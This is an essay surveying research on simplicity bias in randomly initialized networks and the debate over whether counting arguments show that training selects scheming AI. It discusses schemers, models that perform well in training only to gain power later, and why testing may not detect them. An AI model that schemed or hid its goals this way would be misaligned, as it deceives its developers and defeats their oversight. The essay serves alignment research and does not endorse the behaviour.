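# Random-initialization priors as evidence about which goals training selects

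## Background: the counting argument and what random networks compute

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers start with random weights and then train the network, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a few examples at a time and makes the small change to the weights that would most reduce the network's error on them. Since 2018 a group of researchers, most of them at Oxford, has studied what networks compute while their weights are still random. They found that these networks compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones.

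The group wanted to explain why trained networks do well on examples they have never seen. Its result has since come up in a debate in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Researchers there disagree about whether training is likely to produce systems that only pretend to share those aims. One argument that it will relies on counting the goals a system might have. If networks favour some functions over others by many orders of magnitude before training starts, that seems to matter to this argument. But writers have drawn opposite conclusions from the result, and the central experiments used networks with only seven binary inputs.

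### Goals that training does not settle

Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes a model rewarded for collecting gold coins. A model that wants gold coins will collect them. So will a model that wants as many paperclips as possible over all future time, if it understands that it is in training and expects good results now to bring it more power later. Both get full reward, so reward alone cannot distinguish them.

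The paperclip model is a schemer, meaning that it behaves well in training only to gain power later for other ends. Many writers call this a deceptively aligned model, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). That paper describes a learned system that pursues the training objective as a means rather than as its own goal. Carlsmith avoids the term because people use it for several kinds of deception. For example, a model might flatter its users to get a better score today and have no plans beyond that.

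Carlsmith sorts the models that would earn high reward into four classes. A "training saint" values what training rewards, here gold coins. A misgeneralized model values something else that is so closely tied to gold coins that pursuing it also earns the reward. A reward-seeker values the reward itself within what he calls the episode, roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. These three classes need fairly specific goals, but the fourth, the schemer, could have many different ones. A goal of paperclips, staples or happiness over all time would give it a motive to perform well in training, provided that scheming is a good route to power.

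### The strict and the hazy counting argument

The counting argument is that many more goals are compatible with scheming than with the other ways of earning high reward. There are therefore, in some sense, more high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers, so other things equal, one should expect SGD to select a schemer. Carlsmith cites earlier versions by the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Mark Xu. The non-schemers in this comparison include many models nobody would want, since a non-schemer can still have bad goals.

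Suppose N_s of the high-reward models are schemers and N_h are not. If training is equally likely to produce each of these models, the probability that it produces a schemer is N_s / (N_s + N_h), which approaches 1 as N_s becomes much larger than N_h. This is the strict counting argument. Carlsmith takes the risk of scheming seriously but does not rely on this argument.

Carlsmith questions the words "equally likely". They could mean that SGD picks among high-reward models as if by a uniform draw. But the classes differ in ways that might matter to training. For instance, a schemer has to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect, which may reduce its performance. The words could also express ignorance. SGD may well favour some models, but nobody knows which, so each gets the same probability. This is the principle of indifference, and its results depend on which options are given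 equal probability. Carlsmith gives the example of guessing where Bob ate dinner without knowing which cuisine he likes. The area may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. But if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may simply have gone to the Mexican restaurant, so someone who doesn't know his tastes might do better to spread the probability over cuisines than over restaurants.

A count can also mislead by leaving out how strongly training selects. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, yet factories build cars. Carlsmith supposes that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for each suitable goal of any other kind, so a uniform draw would almost always pick a schemer. But if each step of gradient descent can halve the remaining possibilities, a hundred extra steps are enough to cancel that ratio. An informal estimate he passes on is that training a model with over a trillion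 weights may take more than a million steps. Carlsmith says he made up the ratio, but the example still shows that a lopsided count is weak evidence unless one also knows the strength and direction of selection.

Carlsmith relies instead on a looser argument, the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a good reason to think training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of ways still matters, since he does not give comparable weight to a model performing well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, which would require a very particular goal. But he no longer infers a ratio of probabilities from a ratio of counts. He calls the argument "unprincipled and informal" and would like a better one. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a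 goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its own situation and was trained by standard methods. Counting contributes a fair part of that estimate.

Both versions refer to counting goals, but it is not obvious how to count them. Carlsmith grants in a footnote that the space of goals looks infinite, so "count" loosely stands for a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets of possibilities. For neural networks, one measure is already available because developers draw the starting weights from a known random distribution. This gives a measure over weights, and through them over the functions that networks compute. Much of the disagreement is about the further step from functions to goals.

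### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) supplied the basic vocabulary in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. A function here is a pairing of inputs with outputs, regardless of how the network produces them, and many settings of the weights give the same function. For example, swapping two neurons within a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs.

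The initialization distribution is the random distribution from which developers draw the weights before training. Together with the parameter-function map it fixes the network prior, P(f): the probability that a network with freshly drawn weights computes the function f. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, write it as an integral:

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(Θ) = f] P_par(Θ) dΘ

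Θ is a complete setting of the weights, N(Θ) is the function the network computes with that setting, and P_par is the initialization distribution. The bracketed term is 1 when the network computes f and 0 otherwise, so the integral adds up the probability of all the settings that give f. P(f) is therefore the share of weight space that gives f, with regions near the centre of the initialization distribution counting for more.

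Even the smallest example shows how uneven the shares can be. Take a network with one binary input x and one weight w, which outputs 1 if w·x is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. When w is positive, the output equals the input. When w is negative, the output is always 0. If w is equally likely to be positive or negative, these two functions each have probability one half, and the other two functions from one bit to one bit, "always 1" and "the opposite of the input", have probability zero.

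### Sampling networks with seven inputs

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for interesting networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it by brute-force sampling on a problem small enough for the same function to turn up more than once.

They looked at Boolean functions that take seven binary digits and return one. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so listing a function's outputs in numerical order of the inputs gives a string of 128 bits. "Always 0" is 128 zeros, "return the first digit" is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, and "return the last digit" is 01 repeated 64 times. There are 2^128 such strings, about 3.4 × 10^38, and most have no pattern.

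The network had two hidden layers of 40 neurons each, with ReLU activations, which keep positive values and set negative values to zero. The team checked that the network could express almost all of the 2^128 functions, so that any unevenness in how often functions appeared would not just reflect limits on what it could express. They then drew random weights and recorded which function the network computed, 10 billion times for one initialization distribution and 10 million times for each of several others.

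Some functions came up again and again in the 10 billion draws, and the frequencies covered as many orders of magnitude as a sample of that size can reveal. If all the functions had been equally likely, the chance of even a single repeat would have been below one in 10^18. Using Gaussian or uniform weights, with larger or smaller variance, made very little difference to the overall frequency curve.

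When the functions were ranked from most to least common, their probabilities closely followed a form of Zipf's law, in which the function at rank r has probability 1 / (r · ln 2^128), or about 1 / (89r). That gives the most common function a little over 1 per cent and the tenth about a tenth of that. The formula has no free parameters. Valle Pérez and colleagues extended it to all 2^128 functions to get a range of 39 orders of magnitude in P(f). The observations cover roughly eight of those orders, because ten billion draws cannot show a frequency below one in ten billion. The rest are extrapolated from the formula, since nobody has seen random networks produce a typical patternless function often enough to measure how rare it is.

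The team then compared frequency with simplicity. The ideal measure would be description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. It depends on the programming language only up to a constant, but no algorithm can compute it in general. The team instead used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how well a string compresses. The procedure reads the string from one end and adds each new stretch to a dictionary, so regular strings need fewer entries than irregular ones. The team averaged the number of entries from reading forwards and backwards, then multiplied the average by 7, the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. By convention, they gave the two constant strings the lowest value, 7.

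In a sample of 100 million networks, every function that appeared frequently had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The team excluded functions that appeared only once, because one appearance in 100 million gives an estimated probability of 10^-8 when the true probability may be far smaller. They also tried other measures of complexity, including the size of a minimized Boolean expression for the function and the share of inputs whose output changes when one digit flips. These measures agreed only roughly with one another, but frequency also fell as complexity rose on them. Extra depth seemed, if anything, to strengthen the pattern, since the sampled functions shifted towards lower complexity as the team went beyond two hidden layers, up to a maximum of eight.

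The same method does not work for networks that classify photographs, because different random settings of the weights almost never produce the same function. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead drew 250 random settings for a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images, and recorded how each labelled a fixed set of 1,000 pictures. They calculated the probability of each labelling with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that matches a random network exactly only in the limit of infinite width. Probable labellings again tended to be simple. This support is less direct because the probabilities are approximate and the measure of complexity is coarse.

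### An exponential ceiling

The sampling results fit a general bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for a broad family of input-output maps, and not only for neural networks:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) − b)

K(f) is a computable approximation to the description length of f, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the ceiling by a factor of 2^a. With a equal to 1, a function ten bits more complex than another has a ceiling about a thousand times lower. The constant b, which may be negative, moves the whole ceiling up or down. Both constants depend on the network and the choice of complexity measure, but not on f. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) quote a rough rule that a is the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions the network can produce, divided by the complexity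 of the most complex of them.

The bound comes from a coding argument. Anyone who knows the parameter-function map and the initialization distribution can give each function a code word, using shorter words for likelier functions. A good code spends about log2(1/P(f)) bits on f, so a function that comes up once in 1,024 draws gets a word of about ten bits. A program can rebuild f from its code word and a description of the map and the distribution. The length of the shortest program for f, K(f), is therefore at most log2(1/P(f)) plus a fixed overhead. Equivalently, P(f) is at most 2^(−K(f)) times a constant. The constants a and b are there because the complexity measure in use is only an approximation.

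The inequality gives only an upper bound on a function's probability. A likely function must have a short description, but a function with a short description can be far less likely than the bound allows. The perceptron, the oldest and simplest kind of network, gives an extreme example. The function "output 1 if exactly one of the first two inputs is 1" takes a single line to write down, so its upper bound is high, but a perceptron cannot compute it with any weights, so its actual probability is zero. There are also statistical lower bounds, which show that the functions produced by random draws typically have probabilities near the upper bound on a logarithmic scale. A simple function that the architecture handles badly can still be very rare, since these lower bounds describe typical draws, which will seldom include it.

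The bound applies only if the map is simple compared with the functions it produces, is nonlinear, produces many functions, and sends many settings of the weights to the same function. The map must also not produce mostly pseudorandom outputs, which have short programs but high complexity when measured by compression. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet these conditions, and they regard the last one as the least understood.

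Mingard and colleagues list further weaknesses. The rigorous proof covers only true description length, and only when it is large enough, so theory does not yet fully explain the good fit for short strings and Lempel-Ziv complexity. The bound shows that any bias networks have must be towards simplicity, but not that they have one. And since the predicted probability depends much more on the function than on the network, the bound may miss differences between architectures that matter in practice.

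### A theorem about the perceptron

Mingard and colleagues set out to prove that a bias exists in the perceptron, a case simple enough to allow a proof. A perceptron multiplies each of its n binary inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is greater than zero. They left out the threshold term, a constant that networks usually add to the sum. They asked how many of the 2^n possible input combinations a random perceptron maps to 1, and called that number t.

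Every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^(−n). The theorem holds for every initialization distribution that stays the same when any weight changes sign, such as the usual bell curve centred on zero.

Two inputs are enough to show why. Suppose the first weight is larger in magnitude than the second, and only the signs vary.

| Signs of the two weights | Inputs that give output 1 | t |
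|---|---|---|
| plus, plus | 10, 01, 11 | 3 |
| plus, minus | 10, 11 | 2 |
| minus, plus | 01 | 1 |
| minus, minus | none | 0 |

There are four sign patterns, all equally likely, and each gives a different t. The general proof shows that, for any number of inputs n and weights of any size, each of the 2^n sign patterns gives a different t.

With seven inputs, each t from 0 to 127 therefore has probability 1/128. If a function is instead drawn uniformly from all 2^128, its t is distributed like the number of heads in 128 fair coin tosses, which falls between 47 and 81 more than 99 per cent of the time. Only the function that always outputs 0 has t = 0, so a random perceptron computes that function with probability 1/128, compared with 1/2^128 for a uniform draw. A perceptron can express only seven functions with t = 1, so these share a probability of 1/128 and average 1/896 each. For each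 t near the middle of the range, far more functions share the 1/128, so their average probability is much lower.

Mingard and colleagues call this a bias towards low entropy, where entropy measures how evenly a function divides its inputs between 0 and 1. A function that gives almost all inputs the same output is also simple, in the sense that a short logical formula can express it by listing the few exceptions. From this they derive an upper limit on how often a random perceptron computes a function that needs a long formula. For perceptrons with seven inputs, the limit implies that at least 7 per cent compute a function that needs fewer than 64 logical connectives. If functions were drawn uniformly instead, they estimate that the share would be around 2^(−64).

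Entropy is a crude measure of simplicity. "Return the last digit" is about as simple as a function can be, yet it has the highest possible entropy because it divides the inputs exactly in half. In samples from seven-input perceptrons, the team found further differences among functions with the same t, and in some cases these clearly favoured functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The team measured this effect but did not prove it, and it was weaker when the weights were initialized from a uniform distribution than from a Gaussian one. They did prove that, for networks of infinite width, the low-entropy bias grows with each added ReLU layer. The 2019 paper therefore establishes with certainty a preference for lopsided functions, which overlaps with simplicity in the ordinary sense but is not the same thing.

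### Weakening the bias on purpose

Up to this point, the evidence that simplicity bias helps networks generalize was correlational. Networks have the bias and generalize well, but some other property might explain why they generalize. One way to test this is to change the bias and see how generalization changes, but nobody could do that with ReLU networks because their prior hardly changes with the choice of initialization distribution.

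In their 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the simplicity bias by changing the spread of a network's initial weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues had already reported the main experiments in a 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* They replaced ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped activation function. When the initial weights of a deep tanh network are spread widely enough, the network enters what physicists call a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs. The simplicity bias is weaker in that regime.

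The network again took seven binary inputs, but had ten layers of 40 neurons. The team drew the weights from Gaussian distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 8 and estimated each prior from 100 million samples. At a standard deviation of 1, the prior looked much like that of a ReLU network. At 8 it was flatter, but the team estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function.

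Next they trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made any errors on those inputs, and tested them on the other 64. They used a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network currently gets wrong, and repeated the training from 1,000 random starting points. They compared the networks with an unbiased learner, which picks at random among all the functions that fit the training inputs. There are 2^64 such functions, about 2 × 10^19, and this learner did no better than chance on the test inputs.

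When the target function was simple, the network with the narrow initialization generalized much better than the one with the wide initialization. The first typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the second typically learned more complex ones. The gap narrowed as targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets. This is what one would expect of a bias that helps only when the target is simple, and it is consistent with the fact that no learner beats any other when averaged over every possible target.

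Mingard and colleagues explain that a preference of 10^25 to 1 is too weak because the number of functions also grows exponentially with complexity. Complicated functions can therefore be collectively more probable than simple ones, although each of them is very improbable.

The team saw a similar decline when they trained networks with layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or 5,000 from CIFAR-10 (small photographs). A wider spread of initial weights and greater depth both pushed the networks further into the chaotic regime and made generalization worse.

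This is the best evidence so far that the network prior matters to what training finds. However, starting weights with a wider spread change where SGD begins and how it moves from there, as well as the prior, so we can't tell from the training results alone which change caused the harm. Mingard and colleagues address this with a calculation that combines the prior with the training data and leaves out SGD. It reproduces the main features of the trained networks' behaviour, which suggests that the prior was responsible. They were not able to make the bias significantly stronger than it is in an ordinary network, so these experiments don't show what a stronger bias would do.

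### How the results reached alignment writers

The two lines of work shared authors from early on. Joar Skalse and Vladimir Mikulik, both then at Oxford, co-wrote the six-author 2019 perceptron paper, which proved that random networks are biased toward lopsided functions. The same year, they also co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which introduced the phrase "deceptive alignment" and set out the worry that a trained network might hide its goals.

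Skalse later presented the results to a wider audience in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss each other's work. His main claim was that functions that generalize well take up large volumes of parameter space, and that SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume. One reader considered the work the best done on understanding neural networks up to that time, but complained that the papers buried their main ideas under less interesting material. Others accepted that simple functions take up more of the space and were surprised mainly by how little SGD seemed to add.

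The sharpest criticism concerned the measure of complexity. Most problems people care about have continuous inputs, such as the brightness of a pixel, and it matters which inputs lie close together. A table of 128 outputs loses most of that information. The critic's example compared a smooth bell curve with a second distribution made by cutting the same curve into pieces and scattering them far apart. The two are equally complex by the basic measure of information theory, but the scattered version is much harder to describe approximately. Skalse replied that the discrete measures were only a proxy, and that since several of them gave the same result, the ideal measure probably would too. The critic answered that measures may agree on bit strings and still be poor guides to the continuous functions those strings are meant to represent. The critic's response seems right on this narrow point,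 because the sampling experiments tested the different measures only on the same tables of outputs.

Another commenter suggested that the simplicity in question was closer to smoothness than to short program length. Skalse conceded that some functions with very short programs occupy little of a network's parameter space, which later users of the result sometimes overlook. Two examples are copying a binary number from input to output and recognizing palindromes. A fully connected network trained only on odd numbers will not reliably copy even ones, because the rule "each output digit equals the matching input digit" has no compact form in the weights. Skalse took this as a reason to find out which measure of complexity best describes the bias of networks. The examples also show again that the ceiling is one-sided.

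Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on alignment research, found the papers on simplicity suggestive but not conclusive. He thought the argument from description length was too general because it could apply to almost any learning algorithm. Skalse partly agreed. The argument does rule out many algorithms, since it requires a learner with far more parameters than it needs, a simple parameter-function map and some initial bias. But it applies equally to every neural network architecture, and architectures clearly differ in what they learn easily.

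Most of this exchange was about why classifiers generalize. In 2023, Carlsmith applied the result to the argument about schemers, in his report's discussion of simplicity. He cites Mingard's evidence that the initialization distribution puts more probability on simpler functions, along with the theoretical bound that predicts it. He writes that if this evidence is accurate, SGD favours simplicity even apart from any help simplicity gives in earning reward, but adds that he has not investigated the matter in depth. He then considers whether this preference would favour schemers, since a very wide range of goals can lead to scheming and that range is more likely to include a simple one.

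## The case that network priors undermine the counting argument

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), a post replying to Carlsmith, rejects the counting argument altogether. Nora Belrose, who headed interpretability research at the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, and Quintin Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously in future AI systems at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Carlsmith's 25 per cent is for models that are already goal-directed and aware of their situation, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is still very large. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had read a draft of the post, followed about a week later with *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), on existential risk.

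### The same argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope take Carlsmith's argument and replace schemers with networks that overfit, getting the training examples right but failing on new ones. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalize, but to overfit it only has to match the training examples and can do almost anything elsewhere. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit than generalize, so other things equal, one should expect SGD to select one that overfits.

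Many people once believed this. The popular textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) illustrates the worry with polynomials. Infinitely many high-order polynomials pass exactly through a given set of points, and almost all of them are useless for predicting the next point.

Belrose and Pope illustrate how badly the count can go wrong with a network that Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained to add two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function assigns one of those sums to each pair, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions, or about 1.1 × 10^430,100,828. Specifying one of them takes about 179 megabytes. The training set had 992 problems. About 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions answer all of them correctly, so the training data reduce the exponent by only one part in 100,000.

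If training drew uniformly from the remaining functions, the network would get each new problem right with probability 1/19,999, or about 5,000 of the other 100 million. Belrose and Pope tried to compute the share of these functions that get more than half the new problems right, but it was too small for standard high-precision software. A rough calculation with logarithms puts it at around one in 10^185,000,000, since each of fifty million answers has a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right and there are at most 2^100,000,000 ways to choose which fifty million. Yet networks trained on this problem do generalize to new sums.

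The count also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can compute more functions and most of those do badly on new examples. Belrose and Pope say that in practice wider networks usually generalize better, and never worse, as long as developers scale the spread of the starting weights and the size of the training steps to suit the width.

Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues as evidence that deep networks can compute the bad functions. This answers one possible defence of the counting argument, which is that networks cannot compute them. The team trained networks to fail by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks got nearly everything right on the training set but scored below 53 per cent on a test set where guessing scores 50, even though the extra term had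 not used the test examples. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5 per cent on the same task.

So the bad solutions exist, but ordinary training doesn't find them. Belrose and Pope add that the bad networks usually lie close to the good ones in parameter space, and they show a plot of SGD's path passing between the two. The plot uses t-SNE, which flattens many dimensions into two and doesn't preserve distances well, so it is weak evidence about closeness. Finding bad networks by searching for them also doesn't show how much of parameter space they fill. But the accuracy figures are enough to support the main point, which is that a network can fit the training data and fail everywhere else, and that something other than the number of such functions determines what SGD finds.

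### Did people just learn how to avoid overfitting?

A commenter under the post thought the comparison relied on hindsight. The first attempts at training networks presumably went wrong in various ways, including overfitting, and researchers then spent years finding methods that work. The fact that networks generalize today does not show that it was a mistake to expect overfitting beforehand, and we may not yet have found the methods that prevent scheming.

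This point has some merit. The footnote about wider networks describes one such method, and the tanh experiments by Mingard and colleagues also support it. Developers choose the spread of the initial weights, and too wide a spread brings back a good deal of overfitting.

But technique can't account for an error as large as the one in the count. At odds of one in 10^185,000,000, nobody would have found a working method by trial and error, because no adjustment would have produced a visible improvement. Researchers could improve training because it already strongly favoured regular functions. Even the worst setting that Mingard and colleagues tried still favoured simple functions enormously, unlike a uniform draw. A network that overfits in the everyday sense does worse on new examples than on old ones, whereas a uniform draw over functions does no better than guessing. The objection therefore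 explains why early networks were mediocre, but not why the count was so far off.

This objection has more force against the comparison between overfitting and scheming. Researchers can detect overfitting by testing a network on fresh examples, so they were able to find cures by trying a method, measuring the result and trying again. A schemer would deliberately do well on ordinary fresh examples, so the same procedure would not detect it.

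### The mistake in the count

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference. They argue that the principle seems to work for coins and dice because people make them to behave that way, and would use other objects if they didn't. Under a finer description, the principle fails even for a die, which tumbles through every possible orientation in the air but almost never comes to rest on a corner. A coarser description also gives absurd results, because any event either happens or doesn't, so the principle would make every event 50 per cent likely.

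The classic demonstration is Bertrand's paradox, which *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) applies to this debate. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone picks a random chord. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means. It is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if it is drawn through a random point along a radius, perpendicular to that radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. Each method spreads probability evenly over something different, and the problem is stated without specifying which method to use.

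Belrose and Pope cite the philosopher Michael Huemer, who reports that the most common response to such paradoxes is to call the principle of indifference false. Huemer keeps a restricted version, in which one may spread probability evenly over a variable only if it explains the others and nothing more basic explains it. This version could support the argument about schemers. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, one might spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours, and then the overfitting parallel would no longer apply. Belrose and Pope argue against this by denying that networks have a separate place where a goal is stored. Belrose later called that part of the post "an argument in the alternative", and she thinks anyone who rejects the principle outright can skip it.

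The overfitting parallel is much stronger than the general attack on the principle of indifference. Philosophers have long argued about that principle, and a defender of the counting argument could hold that some version of it survives. The addition example holds either way, because it shows that a particular uniform measure, over functions that fit the data, gives a very wrong prediction.

### Where random networks come in

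The published post doesn't use the experiments on Boolean functions; the connection appears in the comments. Turner recalled that a draft had said more plainly that the counting arguments mistakenly count functions instead of parameter settings. He thought the final version was weaker because readers had to work out for themselves that indifference over functions is the wrong kind. Belrose replied that she objects to all indifference reasoning, not just indifference over functions. She wrote that the correct version uses the distribution that developers actually draw the weights from, rather than treating equal volumes of parameter space as equally likely. She would not call this a counting argument, though she allowed that the difference might be one of terminology.

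Her proposal avoids Bertrand's paradox, at least for untrained networks. Bertrand's question about a random chord has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord, but a network's developers have already specified how to draw its initial weights. In the one-weight network described earlier, a uniform measure over functions would give each of the four functions probability 1/4. The initialization distribution gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, without any appeal to ignorance.

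Applied to schemers, the proposal gives a definite quantity. Let D stand for doing well in training and S for the set of weight settings that make the network a schemer. Then

P(S | D) = ∫ 1[Θ in S and Θ does well] P_par(Θ) dΘ / ∫ 1[Θ does well] P_par(Θ) dΘ

The numerator adds up the initial probability of every setting that schemes and does well in training, and the denominator does the same for every setting that does well. Suppose there are a million schemer functions for each honest one, but each has on average a billionth of the honest one's initial probability. The schemers then have about a thousandth of the total. If the average were a millionth instead, the two groups would be equally probable. The number of functions still affects the sum, but we can't draw a conclusion from it without knowing their probabilities. The formula also assumes that training picks well-performing settings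 in proportion to their initial probability, which is a separate claim about SGD.

A later discussion of the post made the same point with two examples. If most lottery tickets lose, your ticket will almost certainly lose, because every ticket has the same chance. Now suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and gets 600 heads. Almost all possible values for the bias are wrong, but it doesn't follow that any estimate must be badly wrong, because the evidence puts nearly all the probability close to 0.6. Another participant replied that one can multiply each count by its probability and keep counting. That is correct, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the probabilities.

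The experiments with random networks give this position its best support, though Belrose and Pope did not use them. The four-digit example shows that a uniform measure over functions leads to a false prediction about trained networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the measure is already wrong by many orders of magnitude before training. Mingard and colleagues came close to testing the overfitting parallel on a small scale. They compared ordinary networks with an unbiased learner that drew uniformly from the functions that fit the data, and the networks easily beat it on simple targets.

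Belrose does not accept the usual interpretation of these results. She wrote that she was studying in what sense networks favour "simple" functions and would be "shocked" if it had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. She and Pope also warn that "simple" can become another word for "likely". If a language gives the shortest descriptions to the most likely hypotheses, calling a hypothesis simple in that language only means that it is likely, and it may not be simple in the ordinary sense. The Boolean experiments partly avoid this problem because the researchers chose their measures of complexity without reference to the network, though those measures agreed only roughly with one another. We can reject a uniform measure over functions without deciding which complexity measure is right, but that choice matters a great deal for a claim about schemers in particular.

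Pope argues that every extra computation requires circuits, which constrain the weights. This is a reason to think that the right measure would favour straightforward networks. His example is a network that does its task but also creates a picture of a llama internally. There are huge numbers of possible llama pictures and seemingly "just one" network that does the task directly, so by a naive count almost every network should be drawing llamas. Pope replies that there are even more networks whose first layers are random and whose later layers do the task.

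The number of possible pictures doesn't give picture-drawing networks an advantage. If a picture takes k bits to specify, there are 2^k pictures, but building any particular one into the weights cuts the number of suitable settings by a factor of about 2^k, so the two factors cancel. The circuits that do the drawing reduce the number of suitable settings further, and a direct network doesn't need them. If the same holds for schemers, the great variety of their goals gives them no advantage, and needing machinery for reasoning about training and power puts them at a disadvantage.

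This is a better argument than the attack on indifference because it gives a positive reason why schemers might be rare. It depends on scheming being an addition to what an honest model does. The llama is clearly an addition, since it has nothing to do with the task. But a very capable model may have to plan ahead and understand its own situation anyway, in which case scheming could require little more of the network. Testing Pope's argument would mean comparing what scheming and honesty each require, and nobody has measured that.

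### Turner's essay

Turner wrote his essay as a memo for a retreat and quotes at length from a draft of Belrose and Pope's post, in which they wrote that the two counting arguments "are counting the wrong things". Turner concludes that the counting argument gives roughly zero evidence for the fear that developers will unintentionally produce a schemer by continuing to enlarge networks, train them to predict text, and adjust them lightly using human ratings of their answers (RLHF).

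Turner says a repaired argument would have to estimate "what volume of parameter-space leads to scheming vs not", or something close to it. That means working out how many parameter settings implement each kind of model, including the many that differ only by swapped neurons. He thinks this is much harder than counting functions, and that anyone who understood networks well enough to do it could probably make basic contributions to the theory of why they generalize. Until someone produces such an argument, he considers the matter closed.

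Turner is right about what a repaired argument needs, but if nobody can estimate the volume that schemers fill, nobody can say that it is small either. He mostly accepts this. He says that he is not arguing that alignment is easy, and that he wants to undo a change of mind that bad arguments caused. How far someone should then lower their probability of scheming depends on how much of it came from the counting argument. Turner thinks it "plummets", which fits someone whose belief rested mainly on that argument.

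Turner's conclusion also excludes training that deliberately makes a system autonomous and goal-seeking. One commenter asked about training capable systems for a very long time, with rewards for outcomes, until they pursue outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", and added that if you train for agency "you might well get agency". Another comment put the chance of scheming at about 5 per cent even in the milder case, and questioned whether "light" still described the training of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which probably already included a good deal of reward for working code. Reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training since the essay appeared in March 2024, so the essay now covers less of what developers do.

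### Does it follow that schemers are rare?

If Belrose, Pope and Turner are right that a uniform measure over functions is not a useful guide to what training produces, the strict counting argument fails. But the initialization distribution might still favour schemers, disfavour them, or treat them much like other models, and a network could learn addition in all three cases. Rejecting the count therefore leaves us with whatever we had reason to believe without it. To put the probability of scheming at 0.1 per cent, we would need positive evidence that it is unlikely. Belrose and Pope briefly mention some, including a claim that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, but they leave the detail for another post.

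Carlsmith's hazy argument survives better than the strict one, and he told Belrose and Pope in comments on a draft that he found it more compelling. They answer with a hazy argument that overfitting deserves substantial weight, absent some further story, because there seem to be lots of ways to overfit. They point out that extensive evidence has shown this argument's conclusion to be false. But it was reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight before that evidence came in and drop the worry once networks generalized, and Carlsmith's hazy argument requires no more than this. Carlsmith also replied that the post leaves out part of the case for scheming, since counting and simplicity arguments both ignore the path that SGD takes.

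Evidence about goals would help more than evidence about answers to sums alone. One writer who discussed the post cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a system to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to go right rather than to get the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games, the system learned to go for the coin, even though astronomically many strange policies would have fitted those games just as well.

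This is encouraging, because a small amount of well-chosen data fixed what looked like a wrong goal. But the researchers could fix it because they could see the system ignoring the coin. Steven Byrnes, another participant, objected that scheming was far beyond this game-playing system's abilities. Nearly any goal is compatible with perfect behaviour in training if a system is able to scheme, so moving the coin would not distinguish a schemer from a system that isn't scheming. Byrnes would accept that counting provides negligible evidence if scheming were already ruled out for some other reason.

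Some critics of the counting argument still think it provides some evidence. In the discussion under *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a reader argued that the choice of measure hardly matters, because friendly goals have a tiny share under almost any measure unless someone builds in a lot of specific information. The writer called this a counting argument about counting arguments and compared it to biology. The vast majority of DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet selection produced legs quite easily. The writer still thinks that counts provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how training works.

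In the addition example, 992 training examples and a bias towards regular functions provide enough information to find addition, even though almost no generic measure gives it a large share of all functions. Whether training data can do the same for goals depends on whether the data distinguish good goals from bad ones, and they may not distinguish a schemer's goals from good ones.

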